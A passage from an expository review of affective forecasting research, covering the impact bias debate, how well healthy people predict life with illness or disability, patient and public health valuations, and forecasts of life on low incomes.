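Hope of a cure is not always a comfort, so an outsider who wants to predict how a patient will feel needs to know what the patient expects as well as what the condition is like. The Michigan researchers did not ask anyone for a forecast, so their study is direct evidence about adaptation but not about immune neglect. Their findings are consistent with those from Texas, where voters warmed to Bush once his victory was settled.

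The result also means that someone who is objectively better off can feel worse. At six months, the patients with permanent ostomies felt better than those with reversible ones, yet almost nobody would choose a permanent disability over a temporary one. Smith and colleagues do not recommend permanent ostomies where reversible ones are possible, but they warn that doctors who encourage unrealistic hopes, for instance after a spinal cord injury, may slow their patients' adaptation.

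## How much of the overestimate comes from the way the question is asked?

Gilbert and colleagues asked Texas voters to forecast their general happiness and later to report it, but only the first question mentioned the election. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people interpret the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined a defeat may hear the first as "How will you feel about losing?" The researchers would then be comparing a feeling about one event with an overall mood, and would record an error even if the forecast was right.

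An example with invented numbers shows how. A voter's mood is usually 6 on a scale from 1 to 9. It drops to 3 when she thinks about her candidate's defeat, which she does for a tenth of the day, so her average mood is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7.

Before the election, she took the question to be about the defeat and answered 3. Her answer to that question was accurate, but it was recorded as overestimating her unhappiness by 2.7 points. If she had understood the question but expected to think about the defeat for half of each day, she would have answered 4.5 and overestimated her unhappiness by 1.2 points. This second mistake, the focusing illusion, is a real error about her future.

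Let *b* be her usual mood, *e* her mood while thinking about the event, *p* the share of the day she spends thinking about it and *q* the share she expects to spend. The error in her forecast is (*q* − *p*) × (*b* − *e*). Misreading the question has the same effect as setting *q* to 1, so researchers cannot tell from the forecast alone whether she misread the question or expected to think about the event all day.

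The two kinds of feeling can differ a lot. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings for several days a few months before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again a few months after. Their day-to-day feelings did not change, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger about the attacks.

### An election and an exam

Levine and colleagues tested their argument using the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, 394 students with a preferred candidate predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. One to three days after he won, they reported how happy they were. At each stage, the researchers randomly assigned each student to rate either their happiness in general or their happiness about the result.

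The wording of the later question, about how happy people actually were, mattered much more than the wording of the forecast question. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted a happiness of 7.43 when asked about their happiness in general and 7.50 when asked about their happiness with the election result. John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. When students later reported their happiness in general, Obama's supporters had overestimated the effect of the result by 0.48 standard deviations and McCain's by 1.44. (Researchers call this measure Hedges's *g*, and conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.) When students reported their happiness about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted it correctly and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected.

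Forecasts and later reports correlated at 0.89 when people were asked how they felt about the election result, and at 0.30 when they were asked how they felt in general. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks because it combines supporters of both candidates, and people who know which candidate they support can predict whether the result will please them.

In a second study, 99 students answered the general question about an imagined victory and then chose which of two descriptions matched how they had understood it. Three quarters chose how they would feel when the result came to mind, and the rest chose how they would feel for most of the day. The first group predicted 7.74 on average, and the second 7.04.

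The third study tried to prevent the misreading. Before a midterm exam, 181 psychology students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after they got their grade. About half first answered two other questions, on how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so they were unlikely to read the general question as another one about the grade. Among the 77% of students who did worse than they had expected, those who answered only the general question predicted 4.42 and reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Those who also answered the extra questions predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, an error of 0.63 points, about a third as large.

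Students who did worse than expected predicted their feelings about the grade itself accurately on average, at 4.34 against a reported 4.04. But individual forecasts and reports correlated at only 0.31 across the group. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam. Even so, an accurate group average is weak evidence that any one student predicted well.

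The extra questions may also have changed predictions in ways other than clarifying the general question. In a fourth study, with 163 students, they raised the predicted happiness after a low grade from 3.48 to 4.94 and cut the share who misread the general question from 63% to 39%. But in the researchers' analysis, the change in how students said they had read the question accounted for only 0.14 of the 1.46-point rise. Students may have been unable to report their own reading accurately, or being asked whether a grade affects their mood may also make people realise that the effect is smaller than they thought.

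### Disputed codings

Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 published studies with 9,870 participants in a meta-analysis. Overall, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers asked people how they felt in general some time after the event. It was 0.37 when they asked after a delay how people felt about the event, 0.16 when they asked the general question immediately, and −0.01 when they asked immediately about the event. The last three figures were not reliably different from zero.

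The dialysis study by Riis and colleagues is in this pool with an overestimate of 0.15, which is too small to be the gap between healthy people's forecasts and patients' mood. That gap was 1.08 points on a scale from −2 to +2, where the standard deviation cannot be much more than 2, so the standardized gap should be above 0.5. The entry may average in other comparisons, such as the patients' estimates of their own mood, which were nearly right. The pool leaves out the California survey and Ubel and colleagues' experiments on disability because neither reported both a forecast and a later feeling.

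Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the meta-analysis had omitted many studies that contradicted its claim, classified others badly, miscoded some, and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. Merging conditions matters because researchers often include a group whose forecasts they have tried to correct. If that group forecasts well and an uncorrected group forecasts badly, averaging the two understates the ordinary error.

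Levine and colleagues replied to Wilson and Gilbert in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), which also gives their critics' recalculated figures. Without the corrective conditions, the overestimate for delayed questions about the event rises from 0.37 to 0.53 and becomes reliably greater than zero. For immediate questions about the event, it rises from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. This second change comes from four of only seven studies. In one, students predicted how they would feel on a spring break vacation. Wilson and Gilbert counted the vacation as a good event for pleasant feelings and a bad one for unpleasant feelings, so that overpredicting either kind of feeling would count as an overestimate. That seems sensible for a vacation, but as Levine and colleagues object, many other events in the pool also stir mixed feelings,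 and their critics did not recode those.

The meta-analysis includes too few studies to show that people predict the intensity of their feelings accurately. It does show that the method matters, because even with their critics' codings, Levine and colleagues found a larger overestimate for general questions asked after a delay than for the other kinds.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an immediate rating. In Gilbert and colleagues' experiment, people read an article about a baby's death and answered questions about the writing before they rated their feelings. Levine and colleagues had coded this as a delay, but Wilson and Gilbert objected that these readers were clearly still thinking about the article. So Levine and colleagues ran a similar experiment. Forecasters who had read a summary predicted 4.92 on average on a nine-point scale of bad feeling. Readers of the full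 article reported 4.33 if they rated their feelings at once, 3.41 if they first answered questions about the writing, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

Levine and colleagues conclude that people predict their immediate reaction well and that even a short distraction can create an apparent bias. But readers asked immediately still felt 0.59 points less bad than predicted, a difference that would have been statistically significant without the correction for multiple comparisons. If the distress fades this fast, an accurate forecast of its intensity holds for only a few minutes.

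### Is misreading just another form of focusing?

Wilson and Gilbert suspected that people who expect an event to matter a great deal focus on it, and therefore assume that any question is about it. If so, the focusing illusion causes the misreading, and the extra questions in the exam study might have worked by reducing the focus on the grade.

The evidence mostly goes against this. Students who considered the election more important were no more likely to misread the question, and students who had answered the extra questions did not expect to think about their grade any less. Levine and colleagues also repeated Wilson and colleagues' space disaster study and asked participants how they had understood the forecast question. Participants who expected to think more about the disaster made more extreme forecasts, and separately, so did those who misread the question. Describing an ordinary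 day first, as in the original study, reduced misreading from 44% to 32%. Part of the improvement that Wilson and colleagues attributed to thinking about other things, including among football fans, may therefore have come from understanding the question better.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how long and how often an event will affect them. Levine and colleagues did not test forecasts of duration in 2012. In their reply, they accept that people fail to foresee how fast they will adapt and expect to think about events more than they do. Wilson and Gilbert maintain that people overestimate intensity as well. Levine and colleagues add that the usual method may also inflate the error about duration. A person asked to predict her mood for each of the next six months may instead be predicting, each time, how she will feel when she thinks about the event.

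### Later tests

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, measured different kinds of forecast separately. They followed 643 students at two universities through a midterm exam, and 706 people, about half of them recruited online, through the 2016 presidential election. Participants predicted how intensely they would feel about the event, how often they would feel that way, and how it would affect their mood. They also answered the general question that such studies usually ask. The table gives the average overestimate in scale points.

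| Forecast | Exam grade, after two days | Election, average of first week and three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Usual general question | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| How often they would feel that way | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |
| Intensity of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the election study measured frequency and mood on an 11-point scale and the rest on a nine-point scale. The difference between intensity and the other measures is too large for the scales to explain. Still, students slightly overestimated how intensely they would feel about their grades.

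The election study measured mood as the share of a day that people spent happy, or angry and scared. People overestimated this share by about 8 percentage points in the week of the election and by about 18 three weeks later. Their forecasts of intensity did not become reliably worse over the same period. The study excluded 313 people who considered a victory by either candidate bad, so the results describe voters with a clear favourite.

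In three further experiments, Lench and colleagues rejected students for a paid study. Relative to their forecasts, students who were led to dwell on the rejection felt unhappy more often than students who planned the next day, but the error about intensity did not clearly change. Varying the pay on offer from $5 to $100 changed the error about intensity but not the error about frequency. These results fit the researchers' view that intensity depends on how important an event seems, and frequency on how often it comes to mind.

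Two of the 2012 researchers led this work, so it is not an independent replication. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* also cites a 2016 study by Doré, Meksin and colleagues, based on ten years of data on Americans' feelings about September 11, as evidence that people predict the intensity of such feelings well. *Using emotion to guide decisions* similarly reports that people predicted the intensity of their feelings better than the frequency or duration, and said they relied on intensity more. The decisions studied included choosing a medical residency and travelling as Covid-19 declined.

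Other researchers have not reached a consensus. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* still describes the overestimate of intensity as robust while noting problems with the method, and *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* calls the status of the impact bias debated. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* treats the general claim of overestimation as too simple, because some studies find accurate forecasts and others find underestimates. The claim that people exaggerate the intensity of every future feeling now looks too broad, but the evidence still supports the narrower claim that they overestimate how much an event will affect their mood over the following weeks. The usual method makes that error look larger than it is.

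### Conditions that last for years

The main concern with a lasting illness is how life in general feels long after it began. Misreading of the survey question could inflate the measured error most here, but the error that remains without misreading is also likely to be largest here. How much misreading affects a study depends on its wording. Gilbert and colleagues' studies of tenure and breakups used the usual general question, so misreading probably explains part of the overestimates they found. Riis and colleagues asked about the share of a week spent in each mood, which is hard to mistake for a question about how people feel when thinking about dialysis. Levine and colleagues themselves class questions about how often people will be in a good or bad mood as direct tests of duration, so their criticism leaves the dialysis result largely intact. It also has little force against the California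 survey, which did not have anyone imagine an event first.

The size of the artifact in the exam study does not necessarily apply to illness. People soon stop thinking about a disappointing grade, but a dialysis patient has to think about treatment several times a week. In the earlier formula, *p* is therefore larger for dialysis, so feelings about the condition are closer to feelings about life in general, and misreading the question causes a smaller error.

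Levine and colleagues also argue that intense feelings matter even when they are rare. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, and their overall mood may be close to what it was before, but they would still do almost anything to protect their other children. Similarly, a healthy person who would give up years of life to avoid dialysis might correctly judge how bad its worst hours are but overestimate how much of the week they fill.

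## How well do healthy people predict life with illness or disability?

Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis predicted an average mood of −0.38, while the patients Riis and colleagues studied reported an average of 0.70. Misread questions cannot explain much of this gap, but patient selection might. If only cheerful patients agreed to take part, the predictions were more accurate than they appear.

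### Were the dialysis patients typical?

The researchers started with 299 patients at nine dialysis centers around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They excluded 45 who were blind, deaf or illiterate, spoke no English or had dementia, and invited the other 254. Ninety (35%) agreed, and raising the payment from $30 to $50 did not increase participation. Of the 90, 69 finished the study and answered at least the required 40% of the prompts, and 49 of them were matched with a healthy person.

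To find out whether the patients who refused were unhappier, the researchers asked 126 of them one question about their mood in a typical week. The first 38 were not asked because of an administrative error. The 79% who answered averaged 0.74, slightly above the participants' average. The 20 eligible patients without a match averaged 0.69, as did 17 patients who answered some prompts but did not complete the study.

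These checks are reassuring but leave some doubt. The patients who refused rated a typical week from memory, during treatment, and many of those who left the question blank said they were too tired to answer. The excluded patients may have had harder lives, and a study of living patients can't include those who have died. A somewhat unrepresentative sample could hide a difference in mood of a few tenths of a point.

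Healthy people predicted a much larger difference between themselves and dialysis patients than the study measured. They estimated 0.67 for their own typical week and −0.38 for a week on dialysis, a drop of 1.05 points. The measured difference between the groups was 0.13, about an eighth as much. Even if the true difference was 0.23, the smallest the study could reliably detect, the predicted drop was more than four times as large.

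Some of the error may be unrelated to illness. The healthy participants remembered their own week as 0.23 points gloomier than it had been, and they may well have judged other people's lives as gloomier than they are too. But even if that whole 0.23 points carried over into the forecasts, it would explain only about a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the patients' mood.

Patients also overestimated how much the illness lowered their mood. The mood they imagined for a life without kidney disease was 0.55 points above their estimate for a typical week, about four times the measured difference. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have imagined the joy of being cured, which would fade, rather than the everyday mood of someone who had never been ill.

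The study provides little evidence about how the patients adapted. Those who had been on dialysis longer were not in a better mood (the correlation was −0.06). They may have adapted during the first three months of dialysis, before they were eligible for the study, or during the months or years of kidney disease that often precede dialysis. The patients rated their general health much worse than the healthy group did, at 3.8 against 2.2 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). But on a scale from 0 to 6, they reported the same tiredness (2.1) and about as much pain or discomfort (1.4 against 1.1). Outsiders may therefore overestimate patients' symptoms as well as the distress the symptoms cause.

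### Patients who predict the result of an operation

The dialysis study compared one group's forecasts with another group's moods. *Are patients accurate forecasters of their emotional response to medical conditions?* (van den Bosch, Roos and colleagues, 2021) screened 5,726 articles for studies that compared medical patients' predicted and actual emotions or quality of life, and kept seven. Only three of the seven followed the same patients over time, and one of those three consisted of interviews with ten people who had back surgery.

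Lee and colleagues (2018) followed 96 American women who had a mastectomy. The 54 who did not have their breasts reconstructed expected their quality of life to fall by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, but it fell by only about 2.6. The 42 who had immediate reconstruction were too optimistic about some of the results. They rated their satisfaction with their breasts half a point lower than they had predicted on a four-point scale, and their attractiveness when unclothed one point lower on a five-point scale.

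Kidney patients were also too optimistic about transplants. In a study of 33 patients, quality of life improved in the year after the operation, but it was 8.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than they had predicted. The dialysis patients made a similar mistake about health. The transplant patients had lived with failing kidneys, but they were outsiders to life after a transplant when they made their predictions.

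People exaggerate the benefit of getting better as well as the harm of getting worse. Immune neglect applies only to the exaggerated harm. The focusing illusion could explain both errors, although the evidence for it in illness is weak. A patient waiting for a transplant presumably thinks a lot about dialysis and less about the problems a new kidney won't fix.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found no study of how well patients predict life with a disease that slowly gets worse, such as a neurodegenerative one. The closest evidence in their review comes from the blogs of 25 terminally ill people, 20 with cancer and five with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which gradually paralyses the body. Healthy people who imagined being in a similar condition used 1.7% more negative emotional words than the patients did, and about as many positive ones. But dying people who blog are probably not typical,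 and they write for readers.

### How far apart are the valuations of patients and the public?

Far more studies compare patients' and the public's valuations of health states than compare forecasts with feelings, and the reviews that pool these valuation studies disagree. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles. On average, patients valued their own health no higher than the public valued the same states from a description, and the two groups also agreed when both valued hypothetical states. Each average difference was 0.01 or less. Dolders and colleagues concluded that health systems could use either group's values to allocate resources.

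By contrast, a meta-analysis of 30 studies in Peeters's doctoral thesis, *Mind the gap* (Leiden University, 2011), found that patients gave higher values than people without the condition. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so the average patient's value was higher than those of about 58% of people without the condition. Patients' values were 0.05 higher by time trade-off and 0.04 higher on a rating scale, but not reliably different by standard gamble. Peeters thinks the standard gamble hides a difference because most people are reluctant to risk death for a cure, which pushes both groups' values towards the top of the scale.

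It is not entirely clear why the two reviews disagree. Peeters included ten newer studies and objects that the earlier team treated several answers from the same people as if they were independent. Peeters also counts only 11 studies in the earlier review, whereas that review's abstract gives 33 articles. Neither review supports a large average gap, but an average over very different comparisons may not mean much.

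In the time trade-off studies covered by the thesis, patients' values exceeded other people's by more when patients valued their own health than when both groups valued the same written description. In the 22 studies that used the same description, patients' values were only 0.02 higher, a difference of about five months over 20 remaining years. In the three studies where patients valued their own health, their values were 0.24 higher, or nearly five years out of 20. Written descriptions probably leave out things patients know about their own lives, such as how they have learned to manage. Peeters prefers a different explanation, that people see their present health as a possession and are reluctant to give it up. Three studies are too few to settle this, and the difference between the two sets of studies was no longer significant once Peeters corrected for the number of comparisons.

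Contact with patients also seems to matter. Members of the public gave values 0.27 standard deviations lower than patients did, while health professionals and people answering on a patient's behalf gave the same values as patients. This fits the finding that students with a paraplegic friend or relative thought paraplegics were mostly in a good mood. *A Systematic Literature Review of Health Utility Values in Breast Cancer* also found that patients gave higher values than the public, but the gap was much smaller for states defined by a treatment than for states defined by the stage of the cancer. The reviewers suggest that people's direct and indirect experience of treatments and cancer stages may account for this.

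Outsiders can forecast badly even when their valuations are close to patients'. If patients and healthy people both overestimate how much an illness lowers mood, as in the dialysis study, both will give up too many years in a time trade-off, and comparing their answers will show only the difference between the two errors. Valuation studies could therefore understate outsiders' errors in predicting feelings. They could also overstate those errors, because people have reasons other than mood for wanting to be healthy.

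### Is recovery from disability complete?

Panel surveys suggest that people adapt to illness less fully than the dialysis study did, where they seemed to adapt almost entirely. These surveys measure the same people's life satisfaction year after year, before and after they become ill or disabled, so researchers can compare each person with their earlier self instead of finding a healthy match.

*New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises the psychologist Richard Lucas's review of such research. He found that people tend to return to their earlier level of life satisfaction within a couple of years of marrying, but that major illnesses and injuries cause significant and lasting decreases. Lucas also studied disability in two national panels, in which 679 and 272 people acquired a long-term disability. Those in the larger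 panel were surveyed for about seven years before the disability began and about seven years afterwards, long enough for any slow recovery to show.

In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, the economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) followed the same people over time and found that those who became disabled regained roughly 30% to 50% of the well-being they had initially lost, depending on the severity of the disability. About 50% to 70% of the initial loss remained. The economists describe the recovery as considerable and their figures as illustrative.

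The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to. The panels measure life satisfaction, which the dialysis study measured much less precisely than mood because each patient answered that question only about four times. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true difference between patients and healthy people on the seven-point scale could be anywhere from about 0.3 in the patients' favour to about 0.7 against them, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting loss of half a point. Mood may also recover further than life satisfaction.

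Outsiders can be too gloomy even when people only partly recover their well-being after a disability. Suppose an outsider correctly predicts the initial drop in well-being but expects no recovery. If people later regain 30% to 50% of the loss, the outsider's forecast of the long-run loss is 1.4 to 2 times too large. That error is serious, but much smaller than the one in the dialysis study. This range is hypothetical because the panel surveys did not ask anyone to forecast. It assumes that outsiders ignore adaptation and make no other mistake.

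### What do physicians believe about disability?

Physicians meet many people with disabilities, and their advice can affect which treatments those people choose. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues surveyed 714 American physicians in 2019 and 2020, with a response rate of 61%. The physicians came from seven specialties, including family medicine, neurology and orthopedic surgery. Of these physicians, 82.4% rated the overall quality of life of people with significant disability as worse than that of other people, choosing one of the two "worse" options on a five-option scale from "a lot better" to "a lot worse".

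People often take doctors' negative perception of patients with disability as evidence of prejudice. Lisa Iezzoni, a professor of medicine at Harvard, pointed out in the university's *Survey finds doctors have negative perception of patients with disability* (2021) that most physicians would not say the same of racial or ethnic minorities. She thought their willingness to say it about disabled people showed how certain they were.

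But the survey does not show that physicians mispredict life with disability. The 82.4% combines physicians who thought life was a little worse with those who thought it was a lot worse, and the panel evidence on life satisfaction suggests the first group may be right about the average. The question also covered every kind of significant disability, from deafness to serious mental illness, and a physician could reasonably answer differently for each. To show misprediction, researchers would need to ask physicians for a forecast on a scale that disabled people had also used to rate their own lives.

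In a survey by Iezzoni and colleagues, only 40.7% of physicians were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients, and only 56.5% strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices. Physicians who take too bleak a view of life with a disability might offer less treatment, but the researchers did not ask about treatment decisions.

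It is also unclear how far these physicians count as outsiders, since 36.2% reported that they or a family member had a significant disability. In the valuation studies that Peeters pooled, professionals gave the same values as patients. Perhaps physicians judge a specific, well-described condition more accurately than disability in general, which may make them think of the most severe cases.

### Depression, anxiety and pain

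If outsiders exaggerated the harm of every condition to the same degree, they would at least rank conditions correctly. *Are preferences over health states informed?* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2017) tested whether they do. It used a version of the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that rates a person's problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from no problems to extreme ones.

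In Sheffield, England, 62 members of the public read six descriptions of health problems. For each, they predicted on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they would be able to do what they wanted, enjoy life, stay independent, be satisfied with their relationships and avoid being a burden. The researchers then used an existing online survey of 8,022 people in six countries, 79% of whom had a diagnosed disease, to estimate how each health problem affected the same five aspects of life. They ranked the six descriptions using these estimates. The two groups had answered on different scales, so the researchers could compare only the rankings.

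Six descriptions make 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on five aspects of life gives 75 comparisons. The public's ranking differed from the patients' in eight of them, or 11%. This figure makes the public look better informed than it was, because in 40 comparisons one description was at least as good as the other in every respect, and any careful reader would order them correctly. In the 35 comparisons that required judgment, the public was wrong 23% of the time.

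In five of the eight errors, the public thought moderate problems with walking would be worse than moderate problems with usual activities, while the patients' answers implied the opposite. The public made this error for every aspect of life. Walking is easy to picture, whereas "usual activities" is vague, though it includes most of what people do all day.

The public also made two errors involving depression. One health state combined severe anxiety or depression with moderate pain and moderate problems with usual activities, but no trouble walking or washing. The other combined only moderate anxiety or depression with extreme pain, severe problems with walking and washing, and complete inability to do usual activities. The public expected the second state to be worse for enjoying life and for relationships, but according to the patients' answers, the first was worse for both. Yet the British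 values that economists use to calculate QALYs put the first state at 0.476 and the second at −0.118, which is worse than being dead.

Karimi and colleagues also report that Dolan and Metcalfe (2012) found a loss of enjoyment about ten times as large with anxiety or depression as with mobility problems. Dolan and Metcalfe concluded that the public undervalues mental health relative to physical health. In Karimi and colleagues' own statistical model, severe anxiety or depression similarly lowered enjoyment more than ten times as much as severe pain did.

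These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Karimi and colleagues measured patients' enjoyment by asking how happy they had felt the day before, which is close to asking again whether they were depressed. Someone unhappy for any reason is likely to report both unhappiness and depression, so the two answers will be strongly related even if depression does not cause all of the unhappiness. The public's values also reflect more than enjoyment. Someone who would give up more to be able to walk than to be free of anxiety may care about independence, and could still be right about how both conditions feel.

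The public underrated depression in some comparisons but not others. It correctly expected extreme depression with moderate pain to be worse than extreme pain with moderate depression, when everything else was equal. It also overestimated how much severe depression would reduce independence, compared with a mixture of milder problems that included difficulty walking. The 62 volunteers, two thirds of whom had degrees, were not a representative sample, and Karimi and colleagues present the study as a trial of the method. They could not test whether the eight errors were more than chance.

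In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, Ludwig, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues asked 1,700 people with rheumatism or diabetes in Germany and Spain to choose between health states. These patients gave more weight than the general population to mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less to pain and to anxiety or depression. If experience of illness taught people that the public underrates mental suffering, one would expect patients to give anxiety and depression more weight than the public does.

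The results are compatible, however, because the patients in Ludwig and colleagues' study had physical diseases. They knew what it was like to lose the use of their hands or keep to a strict diet, but many had presumably never been severely depressed, so they judged depression as outsiders. People with rheumatism do know about pain, though, and they gave it less weight than the public did, so there is little support here for the idea that outsiders underrate pain. The evidence that outsiders underrate depression is better, because Dolan and Metcalfe's result agrees with the Sheffield result, and both fit Coleman's point that depression tends to stay on the sufferer's mind.

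Outsiders are most clearly too pessimistic about stable physical conditions that people can learn to manage, such as life on dialysis or after a mastectomy. The size of the error is uncertain, and for severe disabilities some of the loss they expect is real and permanent. They tend to be too optimistic about how much a transplant or reconstructive surgery will help. They seem to underestimate how bad severe depression is compared with physical problems, although no study here shows that their forecasts of depression are too optimistic in absolute terms. Their forecasts remain almost untested for diseases that keep getting worse, where a patient may have to adapt again after each new loss.

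## How well do better-off people predict life in poverty?

An illness usually starts at a known time, so researchers can tell who has lived with it. It is harder to tell who has lived in poverty, because many people on good incomes lived on very little in their twenties. The main studies comparing forecasts with reports recorded only respondents' current incomes. Some of their "outsiders" had probably been poor, and some still were.

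In *Would You Be Happier If You Were Richer?* (2006), Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues surveyed working women in Texas. Each woman estimated what share of the previous day she had spent in a bad mood, including time when she was "a little low or irritable". The women also predicted the share of time that people in various circumstances typically spend in a bad mood. For household incomes below $20,000 a year, 83 women forecast an average of 57.7%, while the 64 women with such incomes reported 32.0%. For incomes above $100,000, the forecast was 25.7%, and the 59 women with such incomes reported 19.8%. The forecasters therefore expected a gap of 32 percentage points between low and high incomes, but the measured gap was 12.

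The women overestimated how much time others spent in a bad mood, by 26 percentage points for people with low incomes but only 6 for people with high incomes. They made a similar mistake about fringe benefits, expecting a woman without health insurance to spend 49.7% of her time in a bad mood, when the reported figure was 26.6%. They slightly underestimated the bad moods of women with excellent benefits. Kahneman and colleagues attribute these errors to the focusing illusion.

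The figures do not show how well better-off women in particular predict, because the forecasts came from the whole group, including women on low incomes, and the researchers did not report them separately by income. Another reason for caution is that every woman who reported her mood had a job. A forecaster who knew only that someone's household income was below $20,000 may have pictured a person out of work, who could well have been unhappier than the women in the survey.

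Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, covered a wider range of incomes and asked about life satisfaction instead of mood. They surveyed 429 Americans from an online panel, chosen to resemble the national population in sex, age and income. Respondents rated their own lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), then predicted the rating of someone at each of ten household incomes, from $5,000 to $1 million. Their predictions were fairly accurate at $90,000 and above, but much too low at $55,000 and below. Respondents expected the difference between $25,000 and $35,000 to matter far more than it did.

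In a second survey, 315 Americans also predicted how satisfied they themselves would be at each income. They made the same error, so stereotypes of poor people cannot fully explain it. Better-off respondents were not clearly worse at predicting. In the first survey, people's own income made no difference to how strongly they thought income affects happiness. In the second, richer people expected a somewhat stronger link, but the evidence for this was borderline. Dialysis patients also overestimated how much their illness lowered their mood, so people do not necessarily learn how much difference a condition makes by living with it.

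The surveys provide little evidence about the poorest Americans. Only 32 people in the first and 12 in the second had household incomes below $10,000. Aknin and colleagues considered whether these were mostly students and retirees, who may have savings or family to fall back on, and thought it unlikely because their average age was in the mid-30s. But a group made up of two thirds 23-year-olds and one third 60-year-olds would also have an average age of about 35, and its ages would vary about as much as those in the lowest income bracket did. The finding is better supported for incomes between $15,000 and $75,000, which 306 of the first survey's 429 respondents had. Even there, seeing ten incomes in a row, with no other information about the person, may have led people to exaggerate the differences between their answers.

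### Why mood and life satisfaction give different answers

Income is more closely related to life satisfaction than to mood. In a study of 745 women in Columbus, Ohio, Kahneman and colleagues found that household income had a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction and 0.20 with the share of time the women recalled spending in a good mood. Its correlation with their average happiness across the episodes of the previous day was only 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

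With these correlations, a single forecast can overestimate the effect of low income on daily happiness and underestimate its effect on life satisfaction. If the relationships are roughly linear, a woman whose income is one standard deviation below average will be about 0.32 standard deviations below average in life satisfaction and 0.06 below average in happiness through the day. If an outsider doesn't distinguish between the two and expects her to be 0.2 standard deviations below average in "happiness", his estimate is more than three times too large for her daily happiness and more than a third too small for her life satisfaction.

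Outsiders could therefore underestimate poor people's mood and overestimate their life satisfaction. Surveys of forecasts support only the claim about mood. The Americans Aknin and colleagues questioned also underestimated poor people's life satisfaction.

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the measures differ partly because a question about life as a whole probably makes people think about how they compare with others, which they seldom do while eating or watching television. Another explanation is that richer people do not spend more of their time on things they enjoy. In American time-use data, people with household incomes below $20,000 spent about a third of their waking time on passive leisure such as television, compared with about a fifth for those above $100,000. The richer group spent more time working and commuting, which the Columbus women rated as less happy and more stressful.

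A cleaner might enjoy most of her evening watching television and still think of her debts when an interviewer asks about her life. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that the question creates a focusing illusion by drawing her attention to her relative position. But her debts may matter to how well her life is going even when she isn't thinking about them. If so, her answer about her life as a whole includes something that a measure of her mood would miss.

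Later research has revised the claim that income hardly affects mood. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) used more than 450,000 responses to a survey in which Americans answered yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. They reported that emotional well-being rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used over a million ratings of people's mood at the moment they were asked, and found no such limit.

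The two sides then reanalysed the second set of data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found that average mood among 33,391 employed Americans rose by about the same amount each time income doubled. Mood levelled off above $100,000 only for the least happy 15% to 20%. The researchers suggest that a high income may not relieve miseries such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression.

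The relationship between income and mood is weak. The correlation between mood and the logarithm of income was 0.09. The Columbus study found 0.06, but it was too small to distinguish the two figures. Median mood was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a roughly fourfold difference in income had about the same effect on feelings as a weekend and less than a third of the effect of a headache.

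Below $100,000, however, mood rose nearly twice as steeply with income at the 5th percentile of happiness as at the 35th. An outsider who pictures a poor person who is also unhappy for other reasons may therefore exaggerate the effect of low income less than the averages suggest. These comparisons are between people at one time, so some of the difference may arise because cheerful people earn more. The sample also excluded anyone without a job.

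### Do people adapt to poverty?

In *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016) followed almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012 to see whether poverty becomes easier to live with. Life satisfaction was lower when people were poor, and lower still when their poverty was more intense. The researchers found little evidence that it recovered while the poverty lasted.

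In this kind of data, people's life satisfaction partly recovers after disability but recovers little, if at all, during poverty. An outsider who expects no recovery is therefore too gloomy about disability in the long run, but would be close to right about poverty. Someone who has read that people get used to almost anything could make the opposite mistake. For example, an official who assumed that long-term poor people no longer mind being poor would overestimate their life satisfaction.

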